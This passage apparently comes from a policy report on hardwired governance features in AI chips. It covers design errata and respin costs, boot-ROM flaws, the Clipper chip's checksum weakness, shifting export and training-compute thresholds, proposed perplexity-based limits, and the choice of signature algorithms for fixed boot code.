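Chip makers also disable functions that are physically present, either reversibly or permanently. Intel's Alder Lake processors, which went on sale in November 2021, had two types of core. Only the larger type supported AVX-512, a set of instructions for processing many numbers at once, and Intel said the feature was not enabled. Motherboard makers still let users turn it on by disabling the smaller cores, according to PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good*.

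Intel's *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?*, a support page reviewed in March 2022, acknowledges that certain early desktop chips did not have AVX-512 disabled by fuses. Intel planned to use fuses from then on. A motherboard setting cannot reset a fuse, so the change stopped users from turning AVX-512 back on that way, but only on new chips. It also meant that Intel could not later restore AVX-512 on those chips.

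Intel originally told reviewers that it had disabled AVX-512 with fuses. AnandTech disproved this in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review* by running the instructions and measuring the chip's power use. Testing a claim that nobody can bypass a governance feature would be much harder, because inspectors would have to search for a bypass without knowing whether one exists.

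## Design mistakes that cannot be corrected

Fixing a function in silicon makes any mistake in it equally permanent. An erratum is a documented fault in a chip's design, or in the words of a 2011 announcement by Intel, a deviation from published specifications. A manufacturing defect may ruin a single chip, but an erratum is present in every copy made from the design. Microcode patches can correct some errata in processors after sale. If a fault lies in circuits or code that nobody can patch, the manufacturer can still:

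- publish a workaround, meaning software that avoids the conditions that trigger the fault, often at some cost in speed;
- disable the faulty function, or tell owners how to do so;
- make a respin, a corrected version of the chip that requires new masks and helps only later buyers;
- replace the chips it has already sold.

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Its division circuit looked up values in a built-in table that was missing a few entries. Programmers wrote routines that recognised the risky divisions and rescaled the numbers first. Users could also switch off the part of the chip that handled such arithmetic and let slower software do the work. Intel corrected the table in later chips. At first it replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division, but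 in December it offered a new chip to any owner who asked, and it took a $475 million charge.

Workarounds and disabling are much less useful for governance features. Workarounds depend on users wanting the chip to work correctly, as programmers did when they avoided the Pentium's faulty divisions. The owner of an AI chip may welcome an erratum that lets the chip run without a licence. Disabling a faulty licence check also removes the rule it enforces. A designer could include a fuse to switch off a check that wrongly stops licensed chips, but anyone able to burn that fuse could also free a chip from the rule. The remaining options, respins and replacement, are expensive.

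### What a respin costs

A mask set is the collection of stencils a factory uses to print a chip's layers, and each new generation of manufacturing process has needed a more expensive set. The table combines 2016 figures from the chief technology officer of AMD, a chip company, which appear in Baas's *Photomasks*, with later figures from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor*. Smaller numbers in the first column mean newer processes.

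| Process | AMD, 2016 | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | – | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nm | $2 million | More than $1 million |
| 14/16 nm | $4 million | – |
| 7 nm | $8–10 million | More than $10 million |
| 3 nm | – | Approaching $40 million |

Engineers can reuse the masks for a chip's transistors in a respin if they can correct the fault by changing only the wiring above them. This also applies to faults in mask ROM code.

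For a successful AI chip, the delay caused by a respin matters more than the cost of new masks. Nenni (2026), in *Re-Spins Get You Fired, Says Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan*, writes that respins can delay a product by months. NVIDIA's data-centre business had revenue of $26.3 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2024, or about $290 million a day, so a $40 million mask set would have equalled little more than three hours of revenue. A delay does not lose all of that revenue, because customers may buy the older model or wait. Even so, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a governance feature just before launch would be under heavy pressure to ship the chip anyway, particularly if the flaw does not affect customers' work.

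### How often the first version works

A chip design is a first-silicon success if its first manufactured version is good enough for production. The success rate was historically about 30% and fell to 24% in 2022, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, ran a survey with the Wilson Research Group in which 5% of respondents on chip projects reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% two years earlier (Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026)).

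The trend is less certain than it appears from these figures. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 respondents on chip projects, and 5% of them is just 16 people. Recruitment methods changed in 2024, so the older rates are not closely comparable. Processor and AI accelerator projects were also strongly represented, though this makes the result more relevant to AI chips.

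Manufacturers usually find the problem that leads to a respin before they sell the chip, so a failed first version does not mean that customers receive a faulty one. The problem may be with power consumption or timing instead of logic, although Siemens reports that logic and functional errors are still a major cause of respins. The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that checking a design before manufacture regularly misses mistakes that show up in the finished chip, even though verification takes about half of project time.

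Intel now treats a single respin as tolerable. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in May 2026 that designs should go into production in their first version, called A0. He said that engineers who need a B0 version keep their jobs, and anyone who needs further versions is fired.

### Cougar Point and Blackwell

In January 2011 Intel stopped shipping Cougar Point, a support chip for its newest processors, about three weeks after computers containing it went on sale. Some of the chip's connections to disk drives could deteriorate over time. The Register (2011) reported that the chip had passed tests by Intel and computer makers before one maker tested it more intensively and found high error rates. Intel expected to deliver corrected chips within about a month and reach full volume in April. It estimated that the problem would reduce first-quarter revenue by $300 million and that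 repairs and replacements would cost $700 million.

In February, Intel also resumed shipping some of the faulty stock to companies whose computers did not use the affected connections.

The Register put the number of faulty parts shipped to customers at just over 100,000. Intel's $700 million estimate works out to about $7,000 for each of those parts, far more than a whole computer usually cost, so it probably covered many more chips still with computer makers. Semico, a market research firm, considered the flaw easy to resolve because the chip was less complex than a processor and Intel had caught the problem early.

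NVIDIA found a design flaw in its Blackwell AI chip before volume production. In August 2024, five months after the company unveiled the chip, *Nvidia's upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024) relayed a report that the flaw would delay it. Later that month, NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2024) disclosed that the company had changed the chip's mask to improve yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Customers had already received samples, but large-scale production was due to begin in the quarter starting in late October. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the chip "was functional" and that the low yield was entirely NVIDIA's fault (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024, *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says*).

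The mistake was expensive despite early detection. In the quarter when it changed the mask, NVIDIA set aside $908 million for unsellable inventory and excess purchase commitments, mainly because of low-yielding Blackwell material. This is more than Intel's repair estimate for Cougar Point, although NVIDIA was a much larger business. Early detection did allow NVIDIA to correct the design before large numbers of chips reached customers and avoid a recall.

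A recall of AI chips would be far more expensive than either case. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, replacing a million chips with a failed governance feature would cost $30 billion, over 40 times Intel's estimate for Cougar Point. Making the replacements would also take up scarce factory capacity.

People found all three faults because they wanted the chips to work. Nicely needed correct arithmetic, a computer maker wanted reliable disk connections, and NVIDIA wanted more usable chips from each wafer. A licence check that wrongly blocked paying customers would attract attention just as quickly. But if the check let unlicensed chips run, ordinary users would notice nothing wrong, and an owner who discovered the flaw would have a reason to keep it secret. Owners would also be unlikely to exchange their chips for free replacements that enforced the rule properly.

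### Flaws in boot code

A mistake in the boot ROM can undermine every later check in secure boot. Security researchers have found such mistakes in widely sold products. The table describes three of them.

| Chips | Kind of flaw | Products affected | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's A5 to A11 phone chips, disclosed in 2019 | Memory-handling error in the code for USB connections | Seven generations of chips, in iPhones from the 4S to the 8 and X; hundreds of millions of devices | Updates to other parts of the phone; new chips without the flaw |
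| NVIDIA's Tegra X1, disclosed in 2018 | Missing length check in the USB recovery code | Every Nintendo Switch games console then on sale, of which Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million by the end of March 2018, and other devices with Tegra chips | Corrections at the factory for new units; bans from online services |
| Intel's management engine, a small processor inside its chipsets, with the ROM flaw disclosed in 2020 | Memory left unprotected for a short time during start-up | Most Intel chipsets of the previous five years | Firmware updates that blocked known routes to the flaw |

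Attackers could exploit the Apple flaw only through a physical connection, and its effects disappeared when the phone restarted. A separate security processor, whose software Apple could still update, limited the damage because it still protected the owner's passcode and the keys to stored data. On some models, Apple later updated that software to refuse to unlock the data after a suspicious start-up.

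The Tegra X1 had a patchable ROM, but the patches were stored in fuses that only the factory could set. NVIDIA could therefore fix the flaw in new chips, but not in consoles already sold. A patchable ROM is of little use after sale if patches can only be applied at the factory, although allowing later patches would give attackers another target.

Intel released firmware updates for its management engine in 2019. The following year, the security firm Positive Technologies described the underlying ROM error and warned that the updates might not block every way of reaching it. The firm was also concerned about a hardware key shared by an entire generation of chipsets. An attacker who extracted that key could threaten the secrets that individual machines used to prove their identity. A similar flaw in a governance feature could let a modified chip falsely attest that it was running approved firmware.

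In both the Apple and NVIDIA cases, the faulty code handled USB connections, not signatures. Designers put this recovery code in ROM because a factory or repair shop may need to load firmware onto a device when nothing else on it works. Each such function adds permanent code that has to handle data from outside the chip, which is another reason to put as little code as possible in ROM, as OpenTitan does.

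Mitigation was easier for Apple than it would be for a regulator. Most phone owners want protection from thieves, so they install updates and keep strangers away from their phones. Many of the Switch owners who used the Tegra flaw wanted to run software that Nintendo had not approved, so their case is a better guide to governance. Nintendo could not repair the consoles, but it could refuse modified ones access to its online services. AI chips in a data centre may not need any service from their manufacturer, unless the rules make them rely on one for licences.

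### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones and other equipment. It offered strong encryption but let the government listen in with legal authority. Clipper is probably the closest precedent for a hardwired governance feature, because the government wanted it to enforce a rule against the wishes of some of its users. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that AT&T was the only company to make a full product based on the system.

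The chip enforced this access through a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. Two chips setting up an encrypted call agreed on a session key, and each sent a LEAF that contained an encrypted copy of it. Investigators who intercepted the LEAF could read the chip's serial number and ask two escrow agencies for their halves of that chip's permanent key. With both halves, they could recover the session key and decrypt the call. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a LEAF that passed its checks, so users could not simply leave the field out.

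The field had 128 bits:

80 (encrypted session key) + 32 (chip's serial number) + 16 (checksum) = 128

The receiving chip relied on the checksum to detect a false LEAF, because it did not know the sender's permanent key and so could not check the other two parts directly. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that the 16-bit checksum was too short. It had only 2^16 = 65,536 possible values, so a user who kept trying false LEAFs could find one that passed by chance. The encryption would still work, but the government would be unable to recover the key. Blaze described this as a failure of the protocol, the rules by which the chips exchange messages. The encryption algorithm was not at fault.

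NIST, the US standards agency, replied that the designers had known about this limit and accepted it. According to its explanation, reproduced in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), industry had opposed any checksum because a single transmission error in the field could block a call. Industry eventually accepted one on condition that the field did not exceed 128 bits. The designers had also expanded the serial number from 25 to 32 bits to make room for several manufacturers.

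Those seven bits made a considerable difference. NIST quotes a figure of 28 minutes from Blaze for producing a false field, and each extra bit of checksum would have doubled the time:

23 bits: 28 minutes × 2^7 ≈ 60 hours

32 bits: 28 minutes × 2^16 ≈ 3.5 years

NIST emphasised that 28 minutes was too long for setting up a telephone call, which was Clipper's first intended use. The delay mattered less for email and stored files. Tessera, a computer card with a related chip, was designed for such uses. Blaze had tested prototypes of the card, and NIST said the production versions would have additional safeguards.

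NIST offered no such correction for Clipper chips already in use. The checksum was part of a format that all compatible chips shared, and tamper-resistant hardware both produced and checked the checksum. A new chip with a longer checksum could have exchanged fields with an old one only by also accepting the old format, which would have preserved the weakness. To remove the weakness completely, the government would have had to replace the chips at both ends of every call.

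The checksum was probably not the main reason Clipper failed. NIST noted that anyone trying to avoid wiretaps could use a device without escrow or encrypt the message before it reached the chip. Many experts also objected to the government holding keys and keeping the encryption algorithm secret. But Blaze showed that even users of approved equipment could evade the rule, and he needed only the chip's normal interface to do it. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, later reported further attacks on Clipper.

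Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to find the problem in time. The LEAF's details were classified, and Blaze worked out how the checksum behaved by experimenting with cards the National Security Agency had given him. By contrast, NCC Group reviewed Caliptra's open-source ROM code before manufacture.

### Whether smaller circuits avoid the problem

Supporters of hardwired features can reply that these examples involve much larger systems. An H100 has two million times as many transistors as one of Petrie's security blocks. Engineers can test such a small block far more thoroughly and perhaps prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Such a proof could have caught the missing entries in the Pentium's division table. Engineers can also use the same block in many products, so each new design benefits from earlier tests.

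Siemens' survey does not contradict this argument, because it measures the success of whole chips. A low success rate for complete processors is weak evidence about a block two million times smaller, and many causes of respins, such as the interaction of power and software across a chip, may not arise inside the block.

However, a proof can only show that a circuit matches its specification. Clipper's checksum had the length that its designers chose, so a proof of the circuit would not have removed the weakness. A similar mistake in a licence check might be an allowance that is too large or a rule that omits some type of computation. Independent reviewers can look for such mistakes, but they have to question the specification itself.

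Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a finished product can fail because of interactions between its parts, even when a block is correct and passes formal checks. For Petrie's blocks, the search for unchecked routes has to cover the layout of the whole chip, so making the blocks smaller does not reduce this part of the verification.

Manufacturers could reduce the risk by including the hardwired blocks in one generation of chips before any rule depends on them. They could pay outside researchers to look for bypasses, then correct the design in the next generation. This would expose a weakness like Clipper's while it was still harmless, but it would also delay enforcement by at least one product cycle.

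## Numeric limits in silicon when thresholds move

A governance feature can work as designed and still fail because the numeric limit in it is out of date. Governments have set numeric limits on AI chips since October 2022 and on AI training since October 2023, and they have already revised or withdrawn several of them. No chip enforces these limits; companies apply them on paper when they export a chip or report a training run. Even so, their history is the best available guide to how long a limit fixed in a chip would stay useful.

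### Limits on chips and limits on workloads

Some limits restrict a property of the chip, such as its speed, its link bandwidth or the number of other chips it can connect to at full speed. Others restrict a workload, usually by capping the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

A chip can apply a limit on its own properties without outside help. A cap on a training run is harder, because no single chip comes anywhere near it. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, one chip would need

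10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds

to perform 10^26 operations, which is about 7,900 years. A cluster of 30,000 chips would take 97 days. Each chip therefore has to count its own share, and something else has to add up the shares without missing or double-counting any. O'Gara and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether the reported total is complete unless they know which devices were in the cluster.

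RAND's January 2024 "fixed set" proposal avoids this problem by letting chips connect at full speed only within a pre-authorised group, called a pod. Ansari describes a related idea from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. It would keep traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s). SemiAnalysis gives the H100's speeds as 450 GB/s over its fastest links and 50 GB/s over the ordinary network between servers, so the limit would cut the network speed by a factor of 50.

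A limit on pod size also becomes outdated as chips get faster. In 90 days, 256 H100s running at 40% of top speed could perform about 8 × 10^23 operations, while 256 chips that were four times as fast could perform about 3.2 × 10^24. A regulator could require smaller pods for each new generation of chips, and older pods would at least not get any faster.

The bandwidth limit is more likely to fail on chips already in use, because developers are learning to train models with less communication. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a developer could split a training run into smaller tasks that each respect the cluster limit but together exceed the intended total. The paper recommends using fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track total computation. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents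 at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but every improvement in the method makes a fixed bandwidth limit less effective. Ansari also found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other scientific computing, so a designer who hardwired a limit would be guessing at a value that couldn't be changed later.

The limit could be set by a data centre's cabling instead of by the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adapts the fixed set in this way, which is meant to make large training runs take perhaps 100 times longer. A physical switch could allow fast connections about once every 48 hours, to load a model into memory. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but the parties could change the limit by rewiring.

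### How the US export limits moved

Under the first US limits on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, a chip needed an export licence for China if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, reached 4,800 and its links to other chips reached 600 GB/s. NVIDIA's A100 met both thresholds, with 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. About a month later, NVIDIA offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB/s.

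A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test, kept the 4,800 threshold under the name "total processing performance" (TPP), and added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A800 now needed a licence, as did the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links.

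NVIDIA then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. Its TPP was 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under a threshold of 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required a licence at that TPP. But it had fast memory, which helps a chip generate text. In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link bandwidth. NVIDIA expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion. Within three months, the government said it would grant the licences.

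| Date | Change to the US limits |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tests of processing performance and link bandwidth |
| October 2023 | Link test removed, performance density added |
| April 2024 | Corrections to the October 2023 rules |
| January 2025 | Chip controls widened, and new controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations; in May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind the rule |
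| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, based on memory and link bandwidth |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |

The TPP figure in the rules has moved both up and down. The January 2026 change affected how officials judge licence applications, not which chips need a licence, but it opened a route to China for chips with more than four times the TPP that first triggered the controls. The criteria also changed, with link bandwidth used as a test in 2022, dropped in 2023 and restored in 2025. A chip with the 2022 link limit built into its circuits would have met a requirement that lasted a year, and no later message to the chip could have made it comply with a limit on performance density.

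A published rule can itself contain errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected "inadvertent errors" in rules published more than five months earlier, in October 2023. A regulator can fix such errors with a notice, but a manufacturer that had hardwired a wrong number would have needed new masks to correct it.

Manufacturers can already set some chip properties in firmware. SemiAnalysis reported that firmware limited the memory in Amazon's Trainium2 chips to 2.9 terabytes per second, although some of the chips contained memory that could run at 3.2. An export limit set in firmware could be updated as the rules changed, as CNAS proposed, but anyone able to sign the firmware could also remove the limit.

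### Thresholds for training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

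The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The threshold was still 10^25 when Ansari surveyed the rules in April 2026. The European Commission can change it, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

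California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the law, a state agency will review that definition every year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would offset less than two years of growth. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP.

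Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to regulate only the few most advanced developers, they have to keep raising it as training runs grow, and the proposal to raise the EU threshold fits this purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall, because developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Chip limits meant to prevent dangerous training are of this kind, so a chip that takes its number from a law aimed at the most advanced developers would become steadily less useful.

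### How fast a fixed cap loosens

CNAS (2024) warned that as chips and algorithms improve, developers will need less hardware to reach a given dangerous capability. A cap on operations accounts for faster chips because it counts operations rather than time, but it does not account for better algorithms.

Suppose a chip maker fixes a cap of 10^26 operations because a certain capability needs that much, and the requirement then falls threefold each year. After four years:

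3^4 = 81

10^26 / 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24

A developer could then reach the capability with about 1.2% of the permitted operations. A pod of 256 H100s, which seemed far too small at the start, would need about 140 days to perform them.

The threefold rate is close to an estimate that researchers at Epoch AI and MIT published in 2024. They found that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over four years, the computation needed would fall about 11-fold at the slow end of that range and about 780-fold at the fast end.

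| Time for the requirement to halve | Yearly reduction | Cap too loose after four years | Operations that then suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 11 times | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 64 times | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | about 780 times | 1.3 × 10^23 |

These data end before the rapid progress of 2026, and the current rate may well be higher. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in November 2026 that gains in compute efficiency seemed to account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If the requirement now halves every four months, the cap would be 2^12 = 4,096 times too loose after four years.

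Four years is also near the low end of how long a number in silicon would have to last. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing a new feature and displacing older chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the appropriate threshold fell threefold each year, a number chosen at the start would be between 58 and about 5,900 times too loose by the end. Writing the number into fuses at the factory would avoid the design delay, but the number would still be 19 to 73 times too loose after the remaining 2.7 to 3.9 years of use.

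Some evidence supports counting operations. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. The number of operations is therefore a good guide to which of today's leading models is strongest, but a much worse guide to what a fixed number of operations will achieve several years from now. Mertens and colleagues also found that some developers are consistently more efficient than others, so the same cap would allow the more efficient developers to build stronger models.

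### What counts as an operation

Modern AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers have learned to train large models mostly in 8-bit arithmetic with little loss of quality. A meter that counts operations would treat an 8-bit and a 16-bit operation as equal. A meter that counts clock cycles, like the one in Petrie's firmware licence, would allow twice as many operations after a switch to 8 bits. TPP multiplies by the number of bits, so the H100 scores nearly the same in both formats, but under a meter weighted this way, a training run that switched from 16 to 8 bits would use only half as much of its allowance for about the same result.

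The EU threshold refers to floating-point operations, while California's law counts both integer and floating-point operations. A hardwired counter built for the EU definition could therefore miss integer arithmetic. A designer in 2022 also might not have included a counter for the 4-bit formats that later chips added.

A cap on one training run also misses other ways of improving a model. Ansari lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

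- fine-tuning an existing model with fewer operations than the threshold;
- transferring abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, for example by training on its outputs;
- training a small model below the threshold and then adding parameters to it;
- spending more computation when people use the model, known as inference-time compute.

California's definition covers part of this by including the computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. Inference-time compute is harder to include. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes experiments in which models made many attempts at each problem. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, each further percentage point multiplied the cost by a roughly constant factor. For example, if ten times as many attempts raised a score from 30% to 45%, reaching 60% would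 take another tenfold increase. These gains are expensive, but a developer with enough chips can achieve them without any additional training operations.

A chip that capped all its operations would cover inference, but it would also limit ordinary use of the model. To distinguish the two, the chip would have to recognise the workload, which was the weak point of NVIDIA's mining limiter.

### Limits based on perplexity

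In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different unit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text and base shared safety standards on the same measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

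Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

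Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits they proposed could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set the first limit or who would enforce it.

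Perplexity avoids part of the problem with counting operations because it directly reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, since it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on perplexity would also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

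The gap can last for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based on perplexity would have reflected almost none of the progress between the two models.

Comparing companies is difficult as well. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 910. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their scores are

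910 / 1,000 = 0.91

910 / 1,300 = 0.70

The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's window of transformative capabilities. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference if both companies used the same test text.

No operation counter could enforce such a limit, because measuring perplexity means running the trained model on text that was not in its training data. If a manufacturer put the test text in every chip's ROM, developers could extract it and train on it, so the text has to be secret and replaceable. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor runs general-purpose programs and might in principle accept a perplexity test as an update, although the developer would still need to prove which model it had tested.

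The proposal is only weeks old and may never be adopted, but two leading developers are now publicly debating which unit to use. A hardwired operation cap would have fixed that choice years in advance.

### The case for fixed numbers

A fixed number lets manufacturers and data-centre operators plan ahead. NVIDIA, by contrast, had to write off H20 stock after a change it had not expected. A fixed number is also easier to check. Inspectors can measure the link speed of a few sampled chips and know that the rest of the batch has the same limit, whereas an adjustable limit might change after they leave.

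More importantly, nobody can relax a hardwired limit under pressure. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, and by July it had promised to grant them. If a chip's limit had been adjustable, the same pressure could have led officials to raise it on every chip already sold. Two governments that distrust each other might prefer a limit that neither can change, even if it is imperfect.

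Despite this protection, a government under pressure can still allow sales of new chips without the restriction, and within a few years those would make up most of the computing power in use. A fixed cap on operations also becomes less strict every year as algorithms improve, without any official decision. If authorised parties could lower the cap but never raise it, they could correct for this drift while keeping the protection against pressure.

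In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think the thresholds that determine which chips an agreement covers will always be imperfect but are still feasible. They want the parties to monitor and renegotiate them.

Designers can also hardwire the measurement and leave the limit out of the circuits. A compute meter could separately count the operations in each number format and the data sent over each link, then sign the totals. Regulators could then change the threshold, or the weight they give to 8-bit operations, without changing the chip. They would still need new hardware to measure anything the meter doesn't record, so it makes sense to record more than current rules require.

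## Signature algorithms and keys that cannot be replaced

Even if a designer leaves every limit and rule in firmware, the part of the chip that determines which firmware to accept has to stay fixed. New firmware can contain a new signature check, but older code has to verify that firmware before the chip runs it. These checks trace back to the root of trust, where nobody can later change the signature algorithm, the hash function, or the public key (or its hash in the fuses).

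FlexHEG also has a part that updates cannot change. Petrie and Aarne would let an update change the rules for accepting later updates, so the parties could add signers or adopt a new algorithm. But the processor would still start from fixed code that checks the first piece of firmware using the original method.

### What a weakened algorithm would allow

A signature algorithm is secure only while nobody can work out the private key from the public key in a practical amount of time. Anyone who found a fast way to do this could forge licences or firmware as easily as someone who had stolen the key. Rollback protection would not help, because a forger could give the firmware any version number.

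The manufacturer could release new firmware that requires a stronger signature algorithm, but the boot ROM would still accept the old one, so forged firmware would also load. A valid signature would no longer prove that the update came from the manufacturer. The update would fix the problem only if the chip already had a way to permanently disable the old algorithm, and the owner used it before anyone forged a signature.

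One successful computation would break the key for every chip that shares it. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) argues that a key is more worth attacking the more things it signs and the longer it lasts, and gives a device maker's boot key as an example. Suppose that breaking a key costs $100 million, which Petrie's main adversary, with $1 billion, could afford. That is $10,000 per chip if 10,000 chips share the key, but only $100 per chip if a million do.

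The calculation is different for a key that belongs to a single device. A TPM, for example, is a small security chip that holds a computer's private keys. Garrett (2026) estimates in *What do we do with keys?* that physically extracting a key from one costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so a mathematical attack that cost more would add little danger.

A signature algorithm has to stay secure only while the chips that rely on it are in use, because a forged licence is useless once the chip is retired. Encryption may need to stay secure for longer, since an eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them years later. For a hardwired feature that a manufacturer starts designing now, the signature algorithm could have to last well into the 2030s.

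### Three kinds of signature

Elliptic-curve signatures are secure only if a kind of multiplication on a curve is hard to undo. P-256, the most common curve, uses 256-bit numbers, and the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could break it far faster. P-384 uses longer numbers but is also vulnerable to quantum computers.

Lattice-based signatures rely on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. NIST's standard, ML-DSA, uses module lattices, whose repeating algebraic structure makes keys shorter and computation faster but may give attackers something to exploit.

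Hash-based signatures need only a secure hash function. In the simplest version, the signer creates two secret numbers for each bit of the file's hash and publishes the hashes of these numbers. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. Anyone can check the signature by hashing the revealed numbers and comparing the results with the published hashes. Each set of secrets is safe to use only once, because a second signature would reveal more of them. Practical schemes join many sets in a tree, so that one short public key covers them all.

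The table gives sizes in bytes. The LMS entry is for a key that can sign 1,024 times.

| Algorithm | Relies on | Public key | Signature | Suitability for fixed boot code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Elliptic curve | 64 | 64 | Compact and long established, but now under suspicion |
| P-384 | Elliptic curve | 96 | 96 | Compact, but vulnerable to quantum computers |
| ML-DSA-65 | Structured lattice | 1,952 | 3,309 | Resists known quantum attacks; needs more code and memory |
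| LMS | Hash function | 56 | 1,452 | Simple to verify; the signer must never reuse a one-time key |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash function | 32 | 7,856 | Simple for the signer to manage; long signatures |

Signature and key sizes hardly matter for a boot ROM, because a few extra kilobytes are a small part of a firmware bundle and the fuses hold only a hash of the keys. Hash-based signatures suit secure boot particularly well because they add no new mathematical assumption, since secure boot already relies on a hash function to connect the signature to the firmware.

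Size matters much more for Petrie's security blocks, which have about 40,000 transistors each. Checking an ML-DSA signature involves polynomials with 256 coefficients of 23 bits. At six transistors per bit of memory, storing just one takes

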